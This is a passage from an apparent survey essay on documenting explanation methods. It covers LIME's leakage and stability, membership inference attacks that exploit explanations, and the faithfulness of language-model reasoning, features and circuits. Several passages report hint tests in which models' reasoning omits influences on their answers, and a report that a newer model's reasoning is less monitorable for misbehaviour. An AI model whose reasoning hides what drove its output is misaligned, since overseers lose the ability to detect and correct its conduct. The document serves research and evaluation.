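| S1 Information leakage | What explanations reveal about the model and its training data, and how to limit this | The weights leak nothing; the bins may reveal features of the data, such as quartiles |
| S2 Explanation misuse | How many explanations a person would need to copy the model or game it | Possible but not straightforward, because findings about one case are unlikely to hold for others |
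| S4 Explanation quality | Whether the explanation reflects the model's confidence and how well the training data cover the case | Not considered |
| V1 User studies | What tests with people have found | Three studies |
| V2 Synthetic experiments | What tests without people have found | Three simulations |

The S4 entry is short but useful. Suppose one applicant resembles thousands of past borrowers, while another is 19 and earns £200,000. The forest was trained on very few people like the second applicant, so its prediction for him is little better than a guess. LIME's chart would look equally reliable for both, but a loan officer who had read S4 would know to check the data separately.

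### Whether the weights leak information

Under S1, the fact sheet says that LIME's explanations "do not leak any information" because they consist of a local model's coefficients. But those coefficients are information about the bank's model, since they describe how it responds to changes. The claim also contradicts Sokol and Flach's own definition of S1, where they acknowledge that local post-hoc explanations can leak how the decision boundary behaves near the explained case.

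Sometimes one explanation is enough to copy the model. If the bank scored applicants with a weighted sum of ten facts, and LIME ran without bins and reported all ten weights, LIME's list would be the bank's formula, apart from a change of units. This also counts against S2's claim that misuse is unlikely because every explanation comes from a different local model. One list reveals far less about a random forest, but S2 doesn't include an estimate of how many lists someone would need to copy one. Later research found that people can deliberately make explanations of this kind misleading, which the sheet doesn't mention.

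The training data are a separate concern. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a person's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. For a hospital's model, success might reveal that the person was a patient there. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) studied whether explanations help such attacks. The attacker measures how much the weights in an explanation vary and guesses "member" if they vary little. The idea is that training pushes the decision boundary away from the training cases, so small changes to those cases have little effect. Half of the records were members, so random guessing would be right half the time.

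With gradient explanations, the attack succeeded against models of shopping records (600 features) and hospital stays (6,170 features). Both models had almost memorised their training data. Their accuracy was 100% and 98% on training cases, but 75% and 52% on new ones. The attack did no better than guessing against two models with 24 and 127 features, whose accuracy was about the same on old and new cases. It also failed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the input.

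Shokri and colleagues tested LIME on a smaller scale because each explanation takes a few seconds. They ran 20 repetitions on the shopping and hospital-stay data, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members each time. They concluded that explanations based on altered copies resist the attack better than gradients do. They attributed this to the copies looking unlike real data, which can also make the explanations less faithful. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, reaches the same conclusion and reports that feature-based methods with better explanations can leak more. Some of LIME's privacy may therefore come from a weakness in its soundness.

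A failed attack is also only weak evidence of safety, since a later attack may succeed. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, designed two new attacks and tested them on five image classifiers, five datasets and four explanation methods. The new attacks were significantly more successful than earlier ones that use explanations, especially at identifying some members with few false alarms. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes attacks by other researchers that reveal more than membership, by inferring a person's race or gender from an explanation or reconstructing the input from its Shapley values.

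None of these experiments used LIME on loan applications. With only ten facts, the bank's data resemble the datasets on which the attack failed, but a random forest can fit its training data very closely, which makes attacks easier. The bank would have to run its own test, but it would have concluded from the S1 entry that no test was needed.

### Stability and consistency

The S3 entry rightly warns that LIME may explain the same case differently each time it runs. It recommends fixing the random seed and notes that nobody has established how many altered copies of the case are enough.

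Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two measures of the problem. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) takes every pair of runs, computes the share of selected features that the two have in common, and averages the results. Suppose three runs select these features:

- loans, income, missed payment
- loans, income, years in the job
- loans, missed payment, years in the job

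Every pair shares two features out of three, so the VSI is 67%. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) tests whether a feature's weights are statistically equal across runs.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) applies both indices to a model of credit data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. The official version of LIME had a CSI of 65% with bins and 63% without, while the toolkit's own version reached 72%. The VSI was about the same for all three. So LIME's weights were far from stable on data much like the bank's. The randomness from the bins doesn't seem to have been the main cause, since LIME was no more stable without them. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the weights mean different things with and without bins.

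The instability of LIME's explanations varies greatly between datasets. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) built artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divides the cases into six groups, and only three features matter within each group. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. Different runs selected different features, and in several groups LIME mostly picked the features that separate the groups instead of those that matter within them. But when they ran LIME 50 times on each of two criminal records from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, it consistently chose the same five features, including race and age.

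Zhang and colleagues call the COMPAS explanations trustworthy partly because they are so stable. But stability isn't enough, because LIME often picked the wrong features on their artificial data. When they made the copies for one of the groups ten times closer to the case, LIME found the right features.

However, a smaller neighbourhood can make explanations less stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves for a variant called C-LIME that the explanations of two nearby cases differ by at most *L* times the distance between the cases. *L* is the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the copies. Reducing the spread tenfold therefore makes the bound ten times looser, though the actual differences may be smaller than the bound. *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the most stable explanation that still fits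 the model well locally. The sheet mentions the distance weights and the number of copies but not the size of the neighbourhood, which is a serious omission because that setting affects both soundness and invariance.

According to the last sentence under S3, nobody had studied the consistency of LIME's explanations. That was already wrong. In June 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had used their measure of local stability to test whether LIME explains similar cases similarly (*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*). The explanations were fairly stable for a linear model but varied considerably for a neural network. When the researchers added slight noise to pictures of handwritten digits, the classifier's confidence barely changed, but LIME's explanations sometimes changed dramatically. Some of that change may be ordinary variation between runs, because LIME makes new copies for every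 picture.

Two months later, Honegger's *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) evaluated the consistency of LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) on data about house prices and machine failures. Sokol and Flach may have missed the 2018 test because its authors called the property "robustness". They did cite Zhang and colleagues in the main paper as evidence that LIME is unstable.

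LIME's explanations can be accurate even though they are inconsistent. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three methods on two kinds of simple model whose workings can be read directly. LIME appeared to be the least robust but the most accurate. A bank that rejected LIME because of S3 alone might end up with more consistent but less accurate explanations.

### Six evaluations, none of them on tables

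Under V1 and V2 the sheet lists six evaluations, all from the LIME paper, without their results. Ribeiro and colleagues carried out these three with people:

- Participants recruited online chose between the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" and a version trained on cleaned data. The cleaned version did worse on the original test (88.6% against 94.0%) but better on new websites (69.0% against 57.3%). Most people picked the cleaned version from the explanations, with 100 people in each condition.
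- Other participants improved the original classifier by marking words it should ignore. They needed under 11 minutes for three rounds and removed about 200 words on average with the best way of selecting examples.
- Twenty-seven graduate students judged a classifier of wolves and huskies that the researchers had deliberately trained to recognise snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

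The other three replaced people with a program and used reviews of books and DVDs:

- LIME recovered over 90% of the features that two readable models really used.
- Simulated users who distrusted a random quarter of the features judged single predictions better with LIME than with the three alternatives.
- Simulated users chose the better of two forests more often with LIME than with a simpler method that removes features one at a time.

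These are good experiments for a new method, and the snow study still clearly shows that explanations can expose a bad model. But the students saw the same pictures twice, so some might have noticed the snow the second time without any explanation. In the first two studies, the results also depended on which examples people saw. Ribeiro and colleagues also used SP-LIME, a procedure that selects varied cases that together cover the important features, and participants did better with these cases than with random ones. SP-LIME does not appear in the sheet, although some of the evidence listed under V1 is for SP-LIME.

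All six evaluations listed on the sheet used texts or photographs. LIME draws random samples from bins only when the data is in tables, so the sheet's warning about these draws applies to a version of LIME that none of the six tested. None of them tested experts doing their own job either, which is one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels of evaluation. Amarasinghe and colleagues later ran such a test with three fraud analysts, using tables of purchases, and found that LIME's explanations helped no more than fake ones.

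LIME may also be unreliable on tables with many features. When Visani and colleagues explained a credit model with 100 features, LIME gave almost all of them low, similar weights. With so many features, every copy is about equally far from the case, so the distance weights no longer distinguish near copies from far ones. The simulations with reviews don't rule out this problem for tables, so F9 should include it as a caveat.

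### What an independent reviewer would have changed

A reviewer in January 2020 could have corrected several entries without running an experiment. The claim under S1 contradicts the definition of the field, and the 2018 study refutes the last sentence of S3. V1 and V2 should have stated that the method's developers ran all six evaluations and that none used tables. The main paper suggests that LIME's instability raises questions about how its developers validated it, but V2 omits this doubt.

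Other entries became outdated only later. S3 can now include the stability figures for credit data, V1 should include the fraud analysts, and S1 should list the attacks that researchers have tried since. F9 and S4 are still accurate, probably because they describe what the code does and what it omits.

Some entries have survived because hardly any result could contradict them. "May be unstable" is compatible with a CSI of 65% or 99%, and "not straightforward" is compatible with an attack that needs ten explanations or ten million. U1 can't be wrong either, since it only describes measurements that somebody should make. A reviewer would have asked for statements that a test could refute, such as these:

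- **U1:** mean squared error around the case, near the decision boundary and over the dataset, for 500 named test cases, with the size of the neighbourhood.
- **S1:** the weights reveal how the model behaves near the case. Membership inference not tested on tables.
- **S2:** number of explanations needed to reproduce 95% of the model's decisions: not measured.
- **S3:** CSI of 65% on FICO data with bins. Similar cases can get very different explanations.

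The reviewer would also have asked which LIME the sheet describes. The sheet lists *bLIMEy* as the only variant, but *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists more than 35 variants and related methods, including s-LIME and S-LIME, whose names differ only in capitalization. NormLIME combines many local explanations into a global one, so its developers would have to change F4 from "local" to "global". A bank that uses one of these variants needs a sheet for that variant that records the code version and settings used.

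## Describing explanations of language models with the same fields

Sokol and Flach designed the fact sheet for models that classify cases, estimate numbers or form groups. A language model instead writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers now explain its output in ways the fact sheet doesn't mention, including written reasoning, feature labels and circuits.

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. People often take these steps to be the model's reasons.

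A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns the numbers inside a language model into a longer list in which most entries are zero. Researchers call these entries features and give them text labels, such as "refusal", for the concepts they seem to represent.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a circuit as a group of internal components that closely reproduces the whole model's performance on a narrow task. For example, when a model continues the sequence ABABA, some components detect an earlier A and others read the token that followed it, so the model predicts B.

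Suppose the bank replaces its forest with a language model that reads each loan file and writes a recommendation. The file of the woman with three loans includes a note from a branch manager who would refuse her. The model writes that three loans and a missed payment are too risky, and it recommends refusal. An engineer also finds a feature labelled "debt" that is active on her file, and a circuit that seems to compare the number of loans with a limit. Some of the entries might then read:

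| Field | Written reasoning | Feature label | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 Problem type | Text generation (new value) | Text generation (new value) | Text generation (new value) |
| F3 Explanation target | A prediction: one recommendation | An internal component (new value) | A group of internal components (new value) |
| F4 Explanation breadth | Local | Global, for one feature | Cohort: the inputs of one task |
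| F7 Relation to the predictive system | Ante-hoc by the form's definition | Post-hoc | Post-hoc |
| O1 Explanation family | Depends on the text | Association, until somebody changes the feature | Causal mechanism, if somebody has changed the components |
| O6 Explanation audience | Lay | Developers | Developers |
| O10 Provenance | The model | The model, the autoencoder's training texts and the labeller | The model and the inputs used to find the circuit |

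### New values and old ones

A developer could argue for "classification" under F2 because the model picks each token from a fixed list, but explaining how it chose one token wouldn't tell the woman why it recommended refusal. Researchers often avoid this problem by testing models on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Their results are then about classification, so a bank whose model writes whole paragraphs can't assume that they apply to its model.

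The options for F3 are data, models and predictions, and a single feature is none of these. Entering "model" for the debt feature would be misleading, because the label covers only one of perhaps many thousands of features and leaves the rest of the model unexplained.

The values of F4 are sufficient, though authors apply them differently. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, classify both sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing as global. Global suits the label of a sparse autoencoder feature, such as "debt", because the label should be right for any text the model reads. But a circuit only has to reproduce the model's performance on one task, which makes it a cohort explanation on the fact sheet.

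Dhar and colleagues also call both methods model-specific, meaning that they need access to the model's internals. Under F6 the entry would be "model class-specific", because an engineer can train an autoencoder for many different networks. But each trained autoencoder is specific to the model it was made for, so the method and each trained autoencoder need separate entries. Dhar and colleagues recommend both methods for developers only. They describe customers as having little technical or domain knowledge, so the bank would have to translate a circuit into something else before it could tell the woman anything.

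Provenance (O10) matters more here than it did for the forest, because a feature exists only if someone has trained an autoencoder on the model's internal activity while the model processed certain texts. The entry has to name those texts, which may differ from the model's training data, and the person or program that wrote the label.

Invariance (S3) also applies to language models, which usually choose tokens partly at random. The bank can test it by asking for the same recommendation 20 times, with a new random seed each time as for LIME, and counting how often the same main reason appears in the reasoning.

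### Written reasoning that omits a cause

Of all the fields, F7 works worst for written reasoning. Because the same model predicts and explains, the reasoning is classed as ante-hoc and is exempt from the soundness requirement (U1). The exemption is harmless for the two-question tree but not for a language model.

In the notation of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the model first writes the reasoning *c* from the input *x*, then produces the answer from *x* and *c* together. Something in *x* can therefore affect the answer without appearing in *c*. For example, the branch manager's note may have tipped the recommendation towards refusal even though the reasoning mentions only loans and a missed payment. So a developer should fill in U1 whenever the explanation isn't itself the computation, even if the same model produced both.

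Researchers test for such omissions with hints. The version in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random, say C.
3. Ask again, with the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" in front of the question.
4. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to C.
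5. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Suppose the model changes its answer on 80 of 500 questions and acknowledges the hint in 32 of those cases. Its score is 40%. If the model's answers vary from run to run, a few of the 80 answers might have changed without any hint, so the testers should also repeat the original questions.

*Lie to Me* (2026) applied hint tests to reasoning models from several developers. Sonnet, a language model, judged 69.7% of the reasoning faithful, while a pipeline that combined text patterns and another language model judged 82.6% faithful. The two classifiers differed most on hints that invited the model to agree with somebody (by 43 percentage points) and on hints about consistency (by 33). A bank that compared one developer's 70% with another's 83% might therefore be seeing a difference between classifiers rather than models. Faithfulness also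 varied by kind of hint, which the average doesn't show. In every family of models, the reasoning was less faithful about social pressure than about hints that involved breaking a rule, and the branch manager's note is closer to social pressure.

The study also compared the reasoning with the final answer, using a search for keywords.

| Model | Acknowledged the hint in its reasoning | Acknowledged the hint in its answer |
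|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

Keywords are a crude test, and *Lie to Me* treats these rates as indicative only. But the gap is wide enough that the reasoning and the answer should have separate fact sheets. If the bank's staff see the reasoning but its customers see only the recommendation and the reasons given with it, the staff could have a fairly sound explanation while the customers have one that is hardly sound at all.

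A hint test is also open to the objection in the full title of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, that a chain of thought can be faithful without putting the hint into words. Imagine that the note leads the model to look harder at the woman's debts, and that what it then writes about her debts really does produce the refusal. The reasoning would be true as far as it goes, while leaving out what prompted it. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms it would be sound but incomplete. The reverse can happen too, since the reasoning may mention a hint that had no influence on it, which is why the paper warns against relying on a search for words. (Its own experiments used three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for much larger ones.)

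This is a good objection to calling every omission a falsehood, but it helps the woman less, because she can't contest the influence of a note she has never heard of. A developer could satisfy both sides by reporting under U1 how often the reasoning names a factor that changed the answer and how often the answer changes when somebody alters the reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means roughly that an observer is less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. Monitorability and soundness are different properties, but both depend on what the model puts into its reasoning, which can change with a new version. LIME's code stays the same when the bank retrains its forest, so most of LIME's sheet stays correct. Written reasoning has no code separate from the model, so its sheet must name the exact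 model version. Otherwise a bank may rely on a test of a model it no longer uses.

### Labels that fit more than one concept

A feature label can be wrong in two ways. The feature may misrepresent the model's internal numbers, because the autoencoder reconstructs them only approximately, or the label may misdescribe the feature.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second error with a translation model. The English sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but Spanish requires one, and the model writes "El doctor". Suppose one neuron, a single unit inside the network, is responsible for the masculine "el". If the neuron represents doctors, the model has inferred a person's gender from their profession, which is a bias. If it represents men, it only expresses the gender the model has already assigned.

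In training data where every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, the labels "doctor" and "man" both fit the neuron perfectly. Sentences about a female doctor and a male nurse would distinguish the two labels. If the neuron is active for both kinds of sentence, neither label is right.

Lee and colleagues recount an experiment in which Kissane and colleagues found something similar in a real model. Kissane's group identified a feature for refusing requests while the model was processing text formatted as chats, but the feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text. An engineer who had entered "global" under F4 for this feature would have been wrong, even though every chat she looked at had confirmed the label.

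In 2025, Lee and colleagues cited Paulo and Belrose as evidence that the features an autoencoder finds depend on its training data. But the paper's title, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, suggests that features can differ even when the data doesn't. If the features depend on the data, the engineer can name her texts under O10 so that others can use the same ones. If the same texts can produce different features, she also has to train several autoencoders and report under S3 how many features they share. There is some evidence of consistency, though, since autoencoders trained on different language models seem to have some concepts in common.

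Engineers can also test a label by steering, or strengthening or weakening a feature and watching the output. Lee and colleagues describe one success, in which Karvonen and colleagues made a model better at programming tasks that required regular expressions, a notation for searching text, by strengthening related features. But Tan and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of steering varies widely between inputs, and that on some inputs steering fails or has unintended consequences.

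The entry for U1 should therefore cover when the feature is active and what happens when the engineer changes it. Suppose the debt feature is active on 430 of 500 files that mention debt and on 60 of 500 that don't. The engineer needs to report both numbers, because a feature active on every file would get 500 out of 500 on the first count. She should then weaken the feature on files the model had refused, count how many recommendations change, and do the same with some randomly chosen features for comparison.

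### Circuits and the word "mechanistic"

Soundness is easy to apply to circuits because their definition already includes a comparison with the model. The engineer disables everything outside the circuit and measures how well the circuit does the task alone. If the whole model continues 95 of 100 repeated sequences correctly and the circuit continues 90, the circuit recovers about 95% of the model's performance. The circuit and the model may still fail on different sequences, and the result depends on how the engineer disables the other components, just as comprehensiveness depends on the baseline.

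A circuit can be sufficient for a task without being necessary for it. If the bank's model has two groups of components that can each compare the number of loans with a limit, an engineer might find one, confirm that it works alone, and not notice the other. Removing the one she found would not change the model's output, as in the example of the larger of two equal numbers. Lee and colleagues call such explanations underdetermined, because several features can appear to influence the same behaviour and there is no principled way to choose between them.

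The entry under O1 depends on how researchers found the circuit. Sokol and Flach list a model's parameters and other internals among the associations, so a circuit found only by observing which components are active together is an association. It counts as a causal mechanism if researchers change the components and the output changes as predicted.

Even then, the cause is in the model rather than in the world, as with the advice to install a landline, so "causal mechanism of the model" would be a safer entry.

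Many researchers would simply call the circuit "mechanistic", but Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the word:

| Use | What counts as mechanistic | What it tells a reader of the sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms among a model's internal representations | A causal mechanism under O1 |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Use of internals under O10 |
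| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community | Nothing |
| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI, especially language models | Nothing |

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, when he was studying image classifiers at OpenAI. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a prediction. That distinction was clear for image classifiers, but in 2021 the researchers who took up his approach moved on to language models, where an older community had for years been relating behaviour to neurons, layers and attention. The newcomers, often motivated by concern about the risks of AI, published mainly on blogs and forums, and the older community complained that they were rediscovering its results.

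After that, the word "mechanistic" increasingly described who had done the research. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to a popular guide by Neel Nanda that classed activation patching (a technique for testing causes inside a network) as mechanistic, but classed the paper he credited for the technique as not mechanistic. Gradient-based methods, the kind Olah had wanted to set apart, have since become part of mechanistic research.

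Some researchers would narrow the technical definition further by requiring a complete causal path from input to output. The components that continue ABABA wouldn't qualify on their own. The explanation would also have to cover how the model detects a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier B to writing a new one. The developer can complete the fact sheet without settling this dispute, by stating which part of the path the circuit covers and which components were changed to test it.

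### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee and colleagues argue that explanations of a model's internals could become a way to evaluate models, because two models can behave identically for very different reasons. They set three conditions, each tied to a use:

- A claim has to be **falsifiable** before an engineer can use it to repair a known fault. Some possible intervention must be able to prove it wrong.
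- It has to be **reproducible** if it is to reveal faulty reasoning behind acceptable answers. The method should find the same mechanism across runs, and the finding should survive small changes and unfamiliar inputs.
- It has to be **predictive** if it is to warn of failures that nobody has seen yet. It should imply what the model will do under conditions that the researchers haven't tried.

They then rate four families of methods: autoencoders, concept bottleneck models, attention, and probing. Concept bottleneck models predict concepts named by experts and base their answer on those concepts. Attention shows how strongly a model draws on each token. Probing trains a small classifier to predict a property from a model's internal numbers.

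| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three conditions. The ratings are judgements from a position paper that gives no scoring rule for them. The "yes" for probing also shows that a reproducible method isn't necessarily sound. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many badly designed probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and such a misleading result may well recur every time the probe is run.

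"Reproducible" covers several properties that the fact sheet separates. Agreement between runs is stability and resistance to small changes is part of consistency, both under S3, while holding for unfamiliar inputs is closer to completeness (U2). Combining these properties leads Lee and colleagues to use the term inconsistently. They first require a reproducible interpretation to hold on unfamiliar inputs, but later call both readings of the translation neuron reproducible and say that only unfamiliar inputs can distinguish them. With separate fields, both readings would pass on stability and at least one would fail on completeness.

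The fact sheet has no field for falsifiability. V1 and V2 record which tests researchers ran, and one more sentence per test could state the result that would have refuted the claim. Falsifiability would also be the easiest of the three conditions to adopt as a reporting standard, because a developer can meet it before running any tests. Dhar and colleagues' questions about who needs an explanation, what it should explain and how to deliver it are useful for choosing a method, but O6, F3 and O2 already cover them.

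Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 rule that the evaluation should match the claim is also meant to stop researchers from claiming more than they have tested. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evidence by whether it involves people and a real task, whereas Lee and colleagues look at how a claim about the model could fail. A circuit of 400 components that is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive would meet all three of the 2026 conditions, even if no engineer could follow it. Under the 2017 rule, its discoverers could claim that the circuit is accurate, but they would need a study with engineers before claiming that it helps anybody.

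Suppose engineers who see feature labels catch 30 faulty recommendations, while engineers who don't see them catch 20. This application-grounded test would support the claim that the labels help with this task, even if half of the labels were wrong about the model. In that case, Lee and colleagues would object to the labels, and Sokol and Vogt would call them dangerous.

Researchers can sometimes meet the 2026 conditions by claiming less, as the 2017 rule encourages. Kissane and colleagues' feature failed as a label for refusal in general. "Refusal, in text formatted as chats", with "cohort" under F4, would be a narrower claim, and the failure on web text wouldn't count against it.

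## Later reporting forms and legal duties to explain

Sokol and Flach wanted LIME's sheet to be the first of many. Besides the online repository for reviewed sheets, they planned sheets for surrogates and counterfactuals, and a website where others could submit their own. Little seems to have come of these plans. The LIME sheet is the only completed one that is easy to find, though other developers may have filled in the form.

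Speith cites the paper as a list of attributes to compare with taxonomies, not as a form to fill in. Sokol teaches with the form and lists inspection, compliance and certification among its uses, but nobody seems to have required it for any of them.

Sokol and Flach expected some people to find the form too time-consuming. They replied that anyone can fill it in bit by bit, and that the work might improve a method by revealing easy extensions. Filling it in gradually spreads the effort but gives nobody much reason to start. Model cards have an obvious place on Hugging Face beside the models they describe, whereas an explanation method is often just a paper and some code. The forms that other researchers have proposed since are narrower, and each is meant for a more specific user.

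### A card for medical devices

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and two colleagues (2025) propose an explainability card for AI in medical devices. All four work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such devices. They offer the card to start a discussion, and the paper doesn't make it agency policy. They don't cite the fact sheet paper, though the two papers' subtitles are almost the same.

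Half of the card is descriptive. It names the explanation method and its software, the audience, the task and the model, the known limitations and failures, and the design of any validation. They don't specify who should fill it in, but most entries require knowledge that only the device's developer is likely to have. The other half reports measurements under four criteria:

- **Consistency:** does the explanation stay similar when the input changes slightly, for instance because the patient moved?
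- **Plausibility:** does it match what experts marked as relevant?
- **Fidelity:** does it reflect how the model reached its output? This is soundness on the fact sheet.
- **Usefulness:** does it help clinicians do the task better or faster?

Lago and colleagues want testers to follow this order so that doctors spend time only on explanations that have passed the first three tests. They tried those three on a program that detects lesions in mammograms, which they had trained on images of fatty breasts with lesions 7 mm in radius. The test set was 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a single lesion 5 mm in radius. The researchers deliberately made the detector less accurate by using smaller lesions. Because the images were synthetic, they knew exactly where each lesion was.

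They compared two heatmap methods. Ablation CAM disables parts of the network and records the effect on the output, while Eigen CAM highlights the main pattern of activity inside the network. One measure was intersection over union, the area that two heatmaps both highlight divided by the area that at least one of them highlights. If each highlights 100 pixels and they share 50, the result is 50/150 = 0.33.

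When Lago and colleagues lowered the simulated radiation dose or rotated the images, the detector's accuracy stayed stable but the heatmaps changed noticeably. Ablation CAM matched the true position of the lesions significantly better than Eigen CAM, and it also scored higher on fidelity. No doctors took part, so we can't tell from the study whether either heatmap would help anyone find a lesion. This is a serious gap because the researchers cite an experiment in which people spent 140% longer on explanations in the form of graphs than on heatmaps.

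One of their illustrations of fidelity is doubtful. They covered the area that a heatmap highlighted most and ran the detector again, and the prediction stayed the same in both examples. They count the heatmap that hardly changed as low fidelity and the one that changed a lot as high fidelity. But if the prediction doesn't depend on the covered area, both heatmaps may have been wrong to highlight it. A heatmap that changes a lot while the prediction stays the same might also do badly on consistency.

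Testing plausibility before fidelity is also a problem. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the image. A truthful heatmap would highlight the background and score badly on plausibility, so testers would discard it before measuring its fidelity. They would lose the explanation that revealed the fault, as an explanation highlighting snow did for the classifier of wolves and huskies. Dembinsky and colleagues' order is safer because it tests fidelity first.

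### A score sheet for whole systems

IEEE 7001-2021 is a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) explains that the standard has a separate scale for each of five groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The scale for end users has six levels.

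| Level | What an end user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | General information about how the system works |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" about particular cases |
| 4 | Answers to "what if?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user |

The levels rise with what a user can ask. By this summary, the bank's small tree could reach level 3 because it gives a reason for every refusal, even though it is wrong about the woman's salary. Winikoff and colleagues note that the standard's example, an AI for medical diagnosis, doesn't cover how anyone would know whether an explanation gives the actual reason. They consider the existing standards too general to guide developers. The European Union's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, for instance, has only two questions about explanations: whether the developers explained the decisions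 to users, and whether they keep surveying users about their understanding.

Their score sheet, which despite its name contains no scores, describes a whole system instead of an explanation method. A buyer or assessor first works out who needs explanations, what for, and what could go wrong. They then tick boxes and add short notes about these matters:

- access to the source code, the training data, the developers and trusted experts in the subject;
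- veracity, which is whether the explanations give the real reasons (low or high), and what the developers did to ensure this;
- information about how the system works and how well;
- whether explanations are interactive, adapt to the person, and indicate their confidence and scope;
- the concepts in the explanations, such as features, examples or goals;
- the questions the system can answer, and whether it does so automatically.

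The list of questions is more detailed than anything on the fact sheet. For a loan, "how to be?" means finding out what would turn a refusal into an acceptance. An accepted applicant might use "how to still be?" to find out how far her income could fall before she lost the loan. A bank could also fill in the sheet before buying a system, to specify which of these questions the system has to answer.

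Winikoff and colleagues suggest testing veracity by looking for two cases with different outcomes where the explanation of one mentions only features that both cases share. The small tree fails this test because it explains the woman's refusal by her three loans, but the forest would accept someone with three loans and an income of £38,000. Her counterfactual about having one loan fewer is true, but it also fails because it mentions only loans. The test therefore detects explanations that leave something out, but the tester still has to check whether what they include is true.

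The three researchers applied the sheet to six systems. ChatGPT, which they asked to recommend activities for tourists, could answer more kinds of question than they had expected, but they found no information on whether its explanations reflected its actual reasons. A planning program for a service robot kept reliable logs, but developers had to construct each explanation from them by hand. A program that generates medical images had good general documentation but couldn't explain any particular image. These contrasts are useful to a buyer, but only the researchers had used the sheet when they published it, so nobody knows whether two assessors would tick the same boxes.

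ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have a technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, but researchers still disagree about the basic terms. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) says that no universally applicable definition exists and compares four candidates. Köhl and colleagues require an explanation to make any representative of its target group understand the matter, while Chazette requires it only to contribute to the person's understanding. A true letter about income that leaves its reader thinking only pay matters might satisfy Chazette's definition but not Köhl and colleagues'. Leue and colleagues adopt the weaker wording and add that an explanation must have a goal. They also propose making correctness part of the definition, which neither Köhl and colleagues nor Chazette do.

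### A checklist for lists of weights

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, July 2026) proposed a checklist for studies that explain single predictions with a list of weights. Such lists often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that many of these disagreements come from choices researchers don't report.

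For Shapley values, one such choice is what the model's output would be if a feature were absent. The interventional approach replaces the absent feature with values from other cases, whatever the remaining features are. The conditional approach uses only values that fit the remaining features. Suppose a model's output is simply the applicant's number of loans. Every loan is for £5,000, so debt always follows from the number of loans, and the average applicant has one loan. For an applicant with three loans, the two approaches give these outputs:

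| Features present | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Loans only | 3 | 3 |
| Debt only | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| **Shapley value of loans** | 2 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of debt** | 0 | 1 |

The rows for "debt only" differ because the conditional approach takes into account that a debt of £15,000 implies three loans. Averaging over both orders of adding the features then gives debt half the credit, although the model never uses debt. Both answers are correct by their own definitions, but a study that reports only "the Shapley value of debt" doesn't specify which definition it used.

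The authors of a study fill in ten items, R1 to R10:

- **The question (R1 to R3):** the model and the exact output they explain; what counts as a feature and how the chart displays the weights; the baseline.
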